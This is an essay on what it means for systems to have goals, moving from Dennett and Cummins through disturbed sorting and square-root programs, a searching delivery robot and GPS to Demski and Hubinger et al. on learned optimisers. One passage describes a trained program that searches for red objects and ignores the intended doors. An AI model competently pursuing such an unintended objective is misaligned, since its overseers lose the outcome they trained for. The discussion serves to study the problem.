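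A related problem troubled the mathematician Henri Poincaré. One night he felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together, and he seemed to be watching his own generator at work. He disliked both explanations that occurred to him. Either some unconscious part of him had better judgement than he did, or it was an automaton that blindly tried every combination. Dennett, who is sceptical of the introspection, replies that the genius was Poincaré himself, not one of his parts. A successful explanation of intelligence must end in parts that have none, but the whole can still be intelligent. Similarly, Poincaré could be trying to prove a theorem even if neither the process that combined his ideas nor the one that tested them was trying to do anything.

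### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Selection isn't sufficient for purpose, as the crystals and pebbles suggest. When passing tyres leave gravel at the edges of a road, Bickhard and Campbell count this as variation and selection, but they treat explanation by goals as a separate kind that requires an agent capable of having goals. Dennett's argument requires only that selection can produce purpose in the right arrangement, not that it always does.

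A creature that learned its behaviour by trial and error may still lack the readiness to change it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something involves regulating oneself. On a backward-looking reading, past trials and corrections must have shaped the skill. On a forward-looking reading, the person must also be ready to change in response to what happens next. A forager might learn by experience to pick yellow berries, but go on picking them however ill they began to make her. On the forward-looking reading, she doesn't know how to forage. This is debatable as an account of know-how, because a man who can no longer learn anything may still know how to tie a bowline. But it fits the behavioural sense of goal-directedness well, since that also depends on what a system would do if something went wrong.

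Whether selection is necessary depends on how broadly we define it. If it includes gravel and crystals, it is hard to think of any purpose that arose without it, but the definition is then so broad that we can infer very little about purpose from the presence of selection. If it requires rival candidates and a test of their consequences, individuals can develop adaptive behaviour without it, through learning by association. The argument therefore doesn't establish that all purposeful thinking is generate-and-test.

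It makes a better case about origins. Every natural purpose we know of belongs to an organism with a long history of natural selection, or to something such organisms made, and nobody has a good alternative explanation of how purposes first arose. But explaining how purposes arose doesn't settle what they are. Suppose a freak accident assembled an exact duplicate of the walker, with the same apparent memories of the ford. The duplicate would head for the footbridge too. A strict selected-effects theorist would say that nothing in her has a function yet. Dennett attributes purposes to a system when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour, so he could say that she wants to reach the village.

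## In what sense does an ordinary program have a goal?

Dennett attributes purposes to machines as readily as to people. He once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett noted that the rival program contained nothing close to a statement that it should do this.

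Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what such a remark could mean. The remark is simply true if the program constructs the goal as it runs. For example, the program might have a general rule to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest. If that is usually the queen in the opening, the program will construct the goal of bringing out the queen, although the programmer never wrote it down. Cummins is more interested in a program that never constructs such a goal, and he describes several ways in which the information could still be "in" it.

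### How a queen comes out early

Some of a program's information is in its flow of control, the order in which it carries out its instructions. Cummins imagines a program for finding faults in circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. If it is checking a capacitor, the power supply must have passed, so the program doesn't need to store that result. A chess program might consider moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. The programmer meant this to keep the queen on its starting square. But if the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the other pieces' moves score too low and the program soon turns to the queen.

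Other information lies partly in the environment. Cummins could give a visitor directions to his house entirely in left turns, right turns and numbers of houses to pass. If the visitor also had directions to the house of Cummins's friend Paul, he would have to follow both sets, on the ground or on a map, to find out whether the two men live in the same place. In the chess version, the programmer writes tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents respond by threatening the knights, which only the queen can then protect, so the program brings its queen out early. Cummins remarks that the early queen is really the opponent's goal. It is still a flaw in the program, just as directions are at fault if they lead to the bus depot.

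Finally, the program may contain and execute the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that the program thinks it should deploy the queen early, even though this looks like the best case for saying so. A belief has to be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand is at least something like a belief, because the program uses it to work out its moves. The program can't use the queen instruction in the same way, or detect that early queen moves have been losing games. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

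The instruction is stored in the computer's memory, but only the interpreter, the separate program that runs the chess program, reads it there. If an engineer built the same chess program directly into circuits, it would play identically and nothing would read the instruction.

Dennett gives a similar example, a pocket calculator that adds correctly without looking up any rules of arithmetic. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, counts its circuitry as a "tacit" representation, because the circuitry carries information about how to add and its designers gave it that job. Cummins would say the information is there but nothing represents it. They disagree mostly about the word "representation", since both accept that the calculator never consults the rules.

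Having information about early queen moves is different from having them as a goal, though. In the version with the centre tactics, the queen stays at home if the opponent leaves the knights alone, and the program does nothing to get it out. In the version with the explicit instruction, the program may bring the queen out again if the opponent drives it back, but it won't necessarily move a pawn to clear the queen's path. The designer's remark predicts the behaviour of all these programs well in ordinary games, but much less well once somebody interferes.

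### Convergence, representation and feedback

The philosopher Michael Trestman distinguishes implicit from explicit goal-directedness, which are easy to confuse when discussing a program's goals. Implicit goal-directedness depends on how a system changes over time. The system must converge on a certain result from different starting points and despite disturbances. Explicit goal-directedness requires the system to represent the result. Trestman distinguishes both from evolutionary function, and he points out that biologists can often describe what a spider's behaviour converges on before they know how it works or why it evolved.

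A single observation may not reveal even an implicit goal. In an example from Sommerhoff, a lifelike mechanical chicken might peck at a grain just as a live one does, but only the live one would adjust its peck if the grain were moved. Some goals seem to need a representation. An inventor can spend years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine, even though no process can converge on a state that the laws of physics forbid.

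A system can reach a goal without representing it, as a female cricket does when she finds a male by his song. According to the work that Spitzer describes, her breathing tube is built to transmit songs of the right frequency, and each burst of song sets off another short turn and walk. She corrects her course as he continues to sing, without any map of her surroundings, even though the task seems to require recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route.

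The animal behaviourist David McFarland drew finer distinctions, which *Goal attaining systems* (2011) lists with examples. A goal-achieving system recognises when it has reached the goal state, as a doorbell does in a minimal way. A goal-seeking system moves toward the goal state without recognising that it is doing so, like a marble in a bowl. A goal-directed system, such as a thermostat or a human making plans, represents the goal state and acts to bring it about. McFarland's "goal-directed" is much narrower than the behavioural sense and closer to having an explicit goal. In the debate published as *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), he questioned whether the study of animal behaviour needs goal-directed or intentional concepts at all.

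For the cyberneticians, the thermostat needed no further representation to count as purposeful. The feedback in the 1943 proposal by Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow was negative, meaning that a departure from the goal causes a correction that reduces the departure. In 1950 Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls were steering it instead of a driver. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* also connects feedback with a part of Aristotle's final cause that it considers scientifically respectable.

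The feedback account of goals fits the car and the thermostat well, but it is less clear what it implies about a program that has no sensors and only manipulates numbers.

### Sorting four numbers

Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system makes the question easier to test. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint applies the definition to whole physical systems, so the machine and what it works on count as one system, and no part has to be the "optimiser".

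The program below is a bubble sort. It compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger. After one pass the largest number is in last place, so the next pass can stop one place earlier. For the list 3 4 1 2, the program makes six comparisons.

| Comparison | Places | Numbers | Action | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | 3, 4 | leave | 3 4 1 2 |
| 2 | second and third | 4, 1 | swap | 3 1 4 2 |
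| 3 | third and fourth | 4, 2 | swap | 3 1 2 4 |
| 4 | first and second | 3, 1 | swap | 1 3 2 4 |
| 5 | second and third | 3, 2 | swap | 1 2 3 4 |
| 6 | first and second | 1, 2 | leave | 1 2 3 4 |

The program turns all 24 possible orders of four numbers into 1 2 3 4, which looks like a basin of 24 configurations and a target of one, but it can miss that target if the list is disturbed during the run. Suppose someone exchanges the first and last numbers after the third comparison, so that the list becomes 4 1 2 3. The remaining comparisons turn it into 1 4 2 3 and then 1 2 4 3, and the program stops there. None of these comparisons includes the last place, because in an undisturbed run the largest number is already there. In Cummins's terms, "the largest number is in the last place" is control-implicit information, and the exchange has made it false.

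The basin therefore shrinks as the program runs. At the start, all 24 orders lead to success. After the first pass, only the 6 orders with the largest number last do. After the second pass, only 2 do, and at the end only the sorted list does.

A small change makes the program much more robust: it compares all the neighbours on every pass and stops only after a pass with no swaps. After the same disturbance, one pass restores the order and a second makes no swaps. This program recognises when it has finished, so it is goal-achieving in McFarland's sense, although it uses the result only to decide when to stop, not which numbers to swap. If someone overwrites the 4 with a 7, the program will put the 7 in its proper place, but it can't restore the 4.

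### The square root of 2

Newton's method finds the square root of 2 by improving a guess. If a positive guess x is too large, then 2/x is too small, and the reverse, so their average is a sensible next guess:

new x = (x + 2/x) ÷ 2

The table shows runs from two starting points and a third run in which someone overwrites the guess after the second step.

| Step | From 1 | From 10 | From 1, disturbed |
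|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.41667 | 2.74608 | 1.41667, overwritten with 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.41422 | 1.73719 | 10.05 |
| 4 | 1.41421 | 1.44424 | 5.12450 |
| 5 | 1.41421 | 1.41453 | 2.75739 |
| 6 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 | 1.74136 |
| 7 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 | 1.44494 |
| 8 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 | 1.41454 |
| 9 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |

The disturbed run recovers completely, though its guess first gets worse, jumping from 0.1 to 10.05. The program keeps no record of earlier guesses, so an overwritten guess is a new starting point. Every positive number is in the basin, no matter how long the program has been running. A negative guess leads to −1.41421 instead, and a guess of 0 makes the program divide by zero and fail.

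This is a much better example of Flint's optimising system than the first sorting program, but it still needs enough time. If the programmer allows only six steps, the disturbed run ends at 1.74136. The programmer can avoid this with a stopping test that ends the run only when x² is close enough to 2.

Newton's general formula gives the same step in another form, x − (x² − 2) ÷ 2x. A program written this way calculates how far x² is from 2 and uses that error to correct the guess, which is textbook negative feedback. The averaging program never calculates the error, but it produces the same guesses. If purpose is feedback in the behaviour, both programs have a purpose. But whether a program represents its goal may depend on how it is written. The error is zero exactly when the guess is right, so it is a plausible representation of the goal, and the averaging program contains nothing quite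 like it. Neither program compares alternative corrections before choosing one, as a search program would.

Storing the answer wouldn't give a program a goal either. A program that just prints 1.41421 contains the right number from the start, but if someone overwrites that number, the program prints the wrong one.

### Whose goal is it?

A natural objection is that only the people involved have goals. The programmer wanted a sorting program and the user wants to see the cheapest hotel first, while the computer only changes voltages.

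Programming mistakes suggest that a program's implicit goal can differ from what the programmer intended. If the programmer types "smaller" where the comparison should be "larger", the repeating version will sort every list into descending order and restore that order after a disturbance, even though nobody wanted this. The programmer's intention explains why we call the result a malfunction, because a designer's choice can give a program a function. But it is a poor guide to what the program will do when someone scrambles the list.

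The implicit goal is a property of the running system, because it is a fact about what that system converges on, and it can differ from the purpose people have in running it. For example, a user who needs the negative square root of a number but starts Newton's method from 1 will get the positive root.

The answer also depends on what we count as part of the system. If the computer crashes halfway through, the program does nothing, but the user can restart it or do the sum by hand. The user and the computer together can recover from far more failures than the program can alone. Most of that extra robustness comes from the user, who has an explicit goal.

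### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, claim to find more surprising abilities in sorting programs. They are interested in sorting because it resembles the way organs are put in order along a developing body. When experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, for example, the features move to their proper places as it becomes a frog.

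In their version, each of 100 "cells" carries a number and follows its own rule. The cells all act in parallel, without a central program to move the numbers. Under the bubble rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its number is larger. Two other rules imitate the standard insertion and selection sorts. The researchers also froze some cells so that they couldn't start a swap. Other cells could still move some of these frozen cells, but not others.

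All three kinds of array sorted themselves, and they sorted better than the conventional programs when some cells were frozen. When one cell was frozen but other cells could move it, the bubble arrays ended in perfect order in all 100 runs. This is fair evidence of an implicit goal in Trestman's sense. Zhang and colleagues define a goal in much the same way.

Their more striking claim is about "delayed gratification", which means moving away from a goal in order to do better later. They measured "sortedness" by the percentage of cells that were in the right order relative to their neighbours. When sortedness fell and then rose, they calculated:

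delayed gratification = (rise − fall) ÷ fall

The average for the bubble rule was 0.24 with no frozen cells, and it rose to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The average for the insertion rule rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and the selection rule showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bubble and insertion rules backtrack more when they meet obstacles, so the backtracking isn't random.

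The four-number example suggests a simpler explanation. In 3 4 1 2, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in order. The second comparison swaps 4 and 1, giving 3 1 4 2, where only one pair is in order. By the end, all three are. By the same kind of measure, this ordinary textbook program shows delayed gratification without any obstacle or frozen cell. It had no other swap to make, because 4 and 1 were the only neighbours in the wrong order.

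The dip also depends on how we measure how sorted the list is. If we count every pair in the wrong order, not just neighbours, 3 4 1 2 has four, and the count falls 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 as the program runs. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers this count by one. Since the bubble and insertion rules make only such swaps, they never backtrack by this measure, whether or not any cells are frozen.

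The bubble cells also cannot get around an immovable cell, because they can swap only with their neighbours. The stretches of the list on either side of it sort separately, and the order usually breaks just before and just after the immovable cell. That would produce slightly under two errors per immovable cell, and Zhang and colleagues report averages of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors for one, two and three immovable cells.

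Explaining the increase in the index doesn't require a goal. Freezing a cell prevents some swaps and changes the order of others, which could easily affect how often sortedness dips. The conventional bubble and insertion programs showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues describe their rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no cell checks whether its actions have worked. I think this slightly understates the feedback, since the cells keep comparing themselves with their current neighbours and so have local feedback, though none about the whole list.

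Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that followed different rules. Cells with the same rule clustered together during the sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. In a mix of bubble and selection cells, the proportion of neighbours with the same rule peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two labels stood for identical rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest a good explanation, that selection cells reach their places faster. But they also describe the clustering as aiming for a particular value, which a difference in speed doesn't support. To support that description, they would have to push the clustering above and below the value and see whether it returned.

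In the online forum discussion *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim objects that once each number controls its own moves, the researchers are no longer studying the classical algorithms. The objection is reasonable for the clustering, which needs cells with separate rules, but it doesn't apply to the delayed gratification, which the conventional programs also show.

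### Does everything have a goal?

Even if sorting a list is enough for an implicit goal, many programs do not have one. For example, a program that adds 5, 7 and 9 has a running total of 12 after the second number. If someone changes that total to 20, the program does not correct it and finishes with 29 instead of 21. In most ordinary code, disturbing the variables similarly leads to a wrong answer or a crash.

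The idea becomes empty only if we choose the target after seeing the outcome. *Defining optimization* notes that one could call whatever a system ended up doing its target. The adding program would then have been aiming for 29. Naming the target before disturbing the program prevents this, but trivial cases still pass the test. For example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0 passes because it recovers from every change to that variable, even though the program is very simple.

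A ball rolling into a valley also passes this test. It is the same case as the marble that caused trouble for Nagel, which Bedau discusses as the "equilibrium problem". *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) proposes that a goal is an attractor (a state that a system settles toward) that is far from equilibrium. That excludes the ball, which comes to rest and needs no energy to stay there. But it does little to separate programs that have goals from those that don't, because a running computer uses power whether it is finding a square root or adding up a bill.

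Flint counts the ball as an optimising system, but treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom of the valley after a nudge, but a low wall can stop it. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over the wall makes the system withstand more kinds of disturbance. Flint also considers how easily we could give a system a different target. We would have to reshape the valley to redirect the ball, but we can make the program find the square root of 3 just by changing the 2 in Newton's formula to a 3.

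I think this is the right way to treat the ball. It has an implicit goal in the weakest sense, but we learn from this only which disturbances it will recover from. We can't infer that it represents the bottom of the valley, or that it would try something else if a wall stopped it.

Naming a program's goal can add something to a description of its mechanism. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, observes that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, we can view the equation as a kind of purpose, though he prefers to study explicit rules, which specify what happens next. The square-root program can be described either way. The averaging rule predicts every guess, while the equation x² = 2 predicts only where the guesses will settle. But the equation also applies to a program that reaches the same value by a different rule, and someone who knows it can predict the result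 of a disturbance without working through the steps.

A stricter standard would exclude the ball and probably the programs. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a system to initiate an action in relation to a goal, to adapt to disturbances or try other strategies, and to end the action in a meaningful way, which can include giving up coherently. With a stopping test, the square-root program adapts and ends on success. But it starts only when someone runs it, and it has no rule for giving up. If we replace the 2 with −2, which has no real square root, the program keeps correcting its guesses indefinitely without settling on one.

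## What does an explicit search for a goal add?

Unlike the square-root programs, a search program works out where several actions would lead before it takes any of them, and it uses a representation of its goal to choose among them. A delivery robot in a small building can illustrate all the parts of such a program.

### Eight rooms and a parcel

The building has four rooms on the ground floor, G1 to G4 from left to right, and four upstairs, U1 to U4, directly above them. Moving to a neighbouring room on the same floor takes one minute. A ramp between G1 and U1 takes four minutes, and a lift between G4 and U4 takes one. The robot starts in G2 with a parcel for U2.

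The robot's program stores the goal as the name of a room, U2. It also stores a model of the building, which lists the eight connections between rooms and the time each one takes. With the model, the program can work out where a move would take the robot without moving it.

The program then generates 62 candidate plans. Each room has two exits, so there are two plans of one move, four of two moves, and so on up to 32 of five moves. For each plan, the program predicts where the robot would finish and adds up the minutes. It rejects every plan that doesn't finish in U2 and scores the remaining seven by time.

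| Plan | Minutes |
|---|---|
| G2, G3, G4, lift to U4, U3, U2 | 5 |
| G2, G1, ramp to U1, U2 | 6 |
| Four versions of the ramp route with a wasted trip along a corridor and back | 8 each |
| One version that goes up the ramp, down it and up again | 14 |

The program chooses the lift route, although the ramp route has fewer moves. A longer plan could not beat it, because six moves take at least six minutes. The robot sets off only after the program has made this choice.

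Like the coin in the four-step walk, the generator produces candidates without regard to the goal. It lists "right, left, right, left, right" as well as the winning plan. But the coin's walks could be filtered only after each one ended, whereas this selector judges plans by where they are predicted to arrive. Rejecting the 61 plans therefore took some computing time but didn't require carrying any of them out.

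*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) says that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. The paper uses this to answer a puzzle from Plato, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something he doesn't know, or recognise it when he finds it. The robot's program can recognise a route to U2 without already knowing one, because the test checks only where a route ends.

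A program can also use a represented goal without looking ahead. In the lecture slides *Cognitive Modeling*, Goldwater describes "selection without search" as rating the available moves on local information, making the best one and repeating. Suppose the robot's program rates each room by its distance from U2 in floors and rooms. G2 is one floor away, and both of its neighbours are further. If the program settles ties by going right, the robot moves from G2 to G3, returns to G2 and repeats this forever.

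### Letting the goal shape the plans

Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw developed a less wasteful method, called means-ends analysis, for their 1957 program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal.

Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, describes the machinery. GPS has three types of goal: to transform one situation into another, to reduce a difference, and to apply an operator, which is a permitted action. For each kind of task, a programmer supplies an ordering of the differences and a "table of connections" between differences and the operators relevant to them. For the robot, a difference in floor could come first, connected to the lift and the ramp, and a difference in room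 number could come second, connected to moves along the corridor. The method would then work like this:

1. The first goal is to transform "in G2" into "in U2". The room number already matches, but the floor doesn't.
2. The next goal is to reduce the difference in floor. The table offers the lift first.
3. The next goal is to apply the lift, which requires the robot to be in G4. So the program sets up another goal, to transform "in G2" into "in G4". The difference is now in room number, and two moves to the right remove it.
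4. The lift leads to U4. The floor now matches U2, but the room number is too high, so the program adds two moves to the left.

The program produces the same five-move plan without considering any of the other 61. It sends the robot away from U2 at first because the lift is in that direction, which selection without search could not do.

Newell and Simon make the same point with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor generator would propose numbers and test each one. A better one compares the equation with the form of a solution, "X = something", and removes whatever doesn't belong by subtracting CX and B from both sides and dividing by A − C. It makes no wrong steps because the generator already incorporates part of the test. They conclude that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time could examine a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored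 more than a hundred.

Means-ends analysis can miss a better route, though, because it stops at the first one it finds without comparing it with others. If the table of connections listed the ramp before the lift, the program would find the six-minute route and stop there.

GPS is also a clear case of an explicit goal. In the version Newell documents, one memory cell held the name of the current goal, and each goal took 100 to 150 words of memory. The chess program that brought its queen out early had no such record. GPS also constructed new goals as it ran, such as "in G4" in the example, so it had goals by Cummins's standard too. GPS's core contained no facts about any particular task, so a programmer could switch it from symbolic logic to the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle by giving it a different list of routines and data.

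### The same moves from a table

An engineer could run the search once from each room, write down the first move of each best plan, and delete the search program.

| Room | Next move | Room | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | ramp | U1 | right |
| G2 | right | U2 | stop |
| G3 | right | U3 | left |
| G4 | lift | U4 | left |

A robot that follows this table makes the same moves as the searching robot. If someone carries it to another room, it still takes the fastest route to U2. It therefore has an implicit goal by any behavioural test that keeps the building and the destination fixed. The table marks the goal only with the word "stop" beside U2, which the robot doesn't read until it gets there.

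Now suppose the lift breaks down. Someone deletes one connection from the searching robot's model, and its next search produces the ramp route. The robot with the table goes to G4 and waits. Three of its entries are now wrong, because G2, G3 and G4 should all point left.

Next, suppose the lift works again but the parcel is for U1. The searching robot needs one new room name, and it takes the ramp, arriving in five minutes instead of six. The other robot delivers to U2. Again three table entries are wrong (G2, U1 and U2), and nothing in the table marks them as the ones to change.

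If the lift breaks and nobody corrects the model, the searching robot will go to G4 too. A large enough table could also match this robot in every case the engineer foresaw. With eight rooms, eight destinations and eight connections that may each be open or closed, the table needs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 entries. The model needs only the eight connections and their times, and someone can add a ninth room to it without working out every journey again.

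The table is much faster. Reaching U2 from G2 takes five lookups, while the blind search predicts 258 moves if it works through each of its 62 plans from the beginning. A better search would predict far fewer, but it would still have to compute what the table already stores.

People seem to make the same trade-off. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of travelling home from work, which a person can do by habit or by planning on a mental map. Habit relies on stored values that experience adjusts, a form of the law of effect. Planning can take a blocked road into account by changing one part of the map, but it needs time and mental effort. In one study they review, participants who had to remember two numbers during a choice task showed almost no sign of planning. In simulations of the same task,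 agents that planned earned no more than agents that relied on habit. The two can also work together, as when someone checks the traffic report out of habit and then plans a route.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a simple model of when search is worth having. They consider machine learning, in which a training procedure searches for a program that scores well. Training can supply P bits of selection in total, and the program must handle N different cases that each need their own behaviour. Training can spend everything on stored behaviour, divided among the cases. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a program that does x bits of searching by itself in each new case:

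selection per case = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000 and that a program capable of 10 bits of search uses up 500 of that. With 10 cases, stored behaviour gets 100 bits per case, while the searching program gets only 50 + 10 = 60. With 50 cases, both get 20. With 100 cases, the searching program gets 15 and stored behaviour gets 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why a few simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses and not for chess. Search can also be shorter to describe, since a general method for solving mazes may take up less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. However, a training procedure that penalises slow programs favours working out the answers in advance.

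### One journey or many

The searching robot discards 61 plans and then makes one journey. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls the first activity selection and the second control, and argues that discussions of "optimisation" often confuse them. A selection process, which includes both the generator and the selector, can try any of its options, find out how good each one is, and discard it. Only the final choice matters. Filters and natural selection are examples. A controller gets only one course of events, so it can't undo a bad step, and each step affects which steps are available next.

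The difference matters when we measure what such a system achieves. The search lists its alternatives, so we can count that 7 of the 62 plans reach U2. We have to decide what else the moving robot might have done, and the result depends on whether we compare it with a robot that wanders at random or one that stays where it is.

Demski goes through a series of cases.

- A bottle cap keeps the water in, but it has no sensors and makes no corrections.
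- A thermostat senses and corrects. Real ones store the target temperature, but a more complicated device of the same kind might not represent its target in any one place. Demski puts plants here, as very complex thermostats.
- A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is. It probably steers by formula, without comparing alternative paths, though Demski isn't sure how actual missiles work.
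- A chess program is a controller during a game, because it can't take a move back. But it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

The chess program illustrates Demski's claim that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. Such a system can fail in two ways. The search may choose badly among the outcomes that the model predicts, or it may work well but rely on a model that doesn't match the world, as when the robot waits for a broken lift.

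Selection processes can also contain controllers. Evolution selects organisms that are controllers, and a good search has to control how it uses time, because it can't recover the time it spends evaluating a poor option.

The difference between selection and control is hard to state exactly. Perfect information doesn't separate them, since a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Neither does the effect of earlier choices on later ones. When a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, each machine is as good on the tenth pull as on the first, so the options resemble a list of candidates, but the gambler pays for every pull. The swimming bacterium is in a similar position, because it has to swim in a direction to find out where it leads. Demski's best attempt is that only the end result counts in selection, while every outcome along the way also counts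 in control. He then gives natural selection as a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but its trials are whole lives.

By the end he doubts that the terms distinguish kinds of systems at all. They may instead distinguish ways of analysing systems. We can analyse a chess program from inside, as a search through possible moves, or from outside, as a player trying to win a single game. Likewise, the robot counts as selecting when we look at its plans and as controlling when we look at its journey. His doubt seems justified for the labels as wholes. But whether a program computes the results of actions it never takes doesn't depend on how we analyse it.

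### Does an optimiser have to search?

Demski was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The bottle cap isn't an optimiser on this definition, because its designer did the searching for a shape that holds water. The robot's table isn't one either, because it doesn't search, although a search produced it.

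Demski objects that the definition leaves out too much. A plant reaches complicated ends in a complicated environment, and he thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before explicit search. Excluding the missile is harder to justify, because it may have a model and a represented objective and lack only the comparison of options. Newell and Simon's equation-solver is also hard to classify. It represents the form of the solution and works toward it, but never has two candidates to choose between. They count this as an unusual example of search, but a strict reading of "looking for those elements that score high" might exclude it.

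Hubinger and colleagues examine a system's internal structure for a practical reason. Two systems that behave alike in familiar conditions can behave very differently in new ones, and their internal structure helps to predict how. Suppose training rewards a program for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Later the doors are blue, and the mazes contain other red things. A program that had memorised turns would probably move around ineffectively. A program that searches for routes to red things would find them efficiently and ignore the doors. If we know that a program searches, we can expect it to pursue something competently, and we can predict what it will pursue if we also know the objective it represents.

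This reply is a better reason to draw the distinction than to reserve the word "optimiser" for one side of it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming search produces coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A reader commenting on Demski's essay also objects that a machine built on one strategy can imitate a machine built on another. The table with 16,384 entries does this for every closed corridor in the building. So a machine's structure predicts its behaviour only when there is some limit on how much the designer or the training could have prepared in advance, though in most real environments that limit is severe.

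### A goal that does the selecting

Selection alone doesn't make a search goal-seeking. Suppose the robot's program still lists 62 plans, but its test accepts only seven that somebody drew by lottery. It discards as many plans as before, but the robot isn't seeking any particular room. Means-ends analysis, however, gets the robot to U2 without rejecting any complete plans. The two programs that seek U2 are goal-seeking because they compare a represented goal with represented outcomes and use the comparison to determine what the robot does. Selecting among plans is one way to do this.

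The represented outcomes matter as much as the represented goal. If the robot had no model, an engineer could send it on all 62 journeys and keep the one that reached U2 fastest. Engineer and robot together would be looking for a route to U2, but the robot would make each journey without regard to where it led. With a model, the prediction of arrival exists before the journey and helps to cause it. This is the kind of earlier cause that the swallow's autumn departure seemed to need. If the lift and the ramp both close, no plan passes the test, but the program still has the goal of U2 and will find a route as soon as either reopens.

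How the program stores the goal matters less. An engineer might build the test for U2 into a circuit, so that no memory cell contains the room's name. In Cummins's terms, the robot would then execute the test without representing the goal, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition might exclude the robot. But it would still reject plans because of where they lead and find the ramp when the lift closed. The only difference is that it would need rewiring to take on a new destination.

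In the first program, the goal directs the selector and the program as a whole, but not the generator. If we change the goal from U2 to G4, the same 62 plans appear in the same order, and only the verdicts change. In means-ends analysis, the goal also directs the generator. After the same change, the program never considers the lift or the ramp, because the floor already matches.

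## How can implicit and explicit goal-seeking be told apart?

We couldn't tell from a month of perfect deliveries whether the delivery robot was searching for its route or following a stored table. We couldn't even tell exactly what the goal was. If the same woman always receives the parcels at a desk in room U2, the robot might be heading for the room, the desk or the woman.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay on an online forum, gives the example of a program that solves mazes well. It may search systematically through the possible paths, or it may rely on good rules of thumb. A commenter objected that two such programs would behave alike only in the mazes somebody had tried. This is usually right, so experiments can help tell them apart. More observations of the same kind rarely help, and a record can look purposeful merely because somebody discarded the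 failures, as with the coin walks that ended at +2. We have to find situations in which a system that represents its goal would act differently from one that doesn't.

### Five tests

Suppose a man drives to the same bakery every Saturday. He may want the bread and work out how to get it, or he may drive there out of habit. Five changes would help show which.

- Change the value of the end. If the bread made him ill on Thursday, a man who drives for the sake of the bread stays at home. A man who drives from habit sets off as usual.
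- Block the usual route. If he knows the streets and sees that the bridge is closed, he should turn toward the other bridge straight away.
- Give him new information without any practice. If a neighbour mentions that the bakery has moved, he should drive to the new address the first time.
- Allow more computation. If he compares routes in his head, a few minutes' thought before he leaves may produce a better one. A fixed habit gains nothing from the wait.
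- Alter an internal representation. If we could change his memory of where the bakery is, and nothing else, he should drive to the false address. Nobody can do this so precisely to a person, but researchers can do something like it to an artificial neural network.

Each test can mislead. The averaging version of the square-root program recovers from disturbances and improves with more steps, without anything like a representation of its goal. So eventually getting round an obstacle and improving with time are both weak evidence of an explicit goal. Finding a good detour at the first attempt is better evidence, because trial and error can't explain it unless the driver has met similar closures before. The test of value works only if the man doesn't eat the bread again before we watch him, since a new bad experience could weaken even a blind habit. Almost any damage to a memory will change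 what someone does, so the change in behaviour has to match the change in the memory to count as evidence.

### Rats that no longer want the food

Psychologists call the test of value "outcome devaluation". Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic version in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrived from time to time regardless of what the rats did. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat, and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats became ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others after eating the free ones. Finally, all the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

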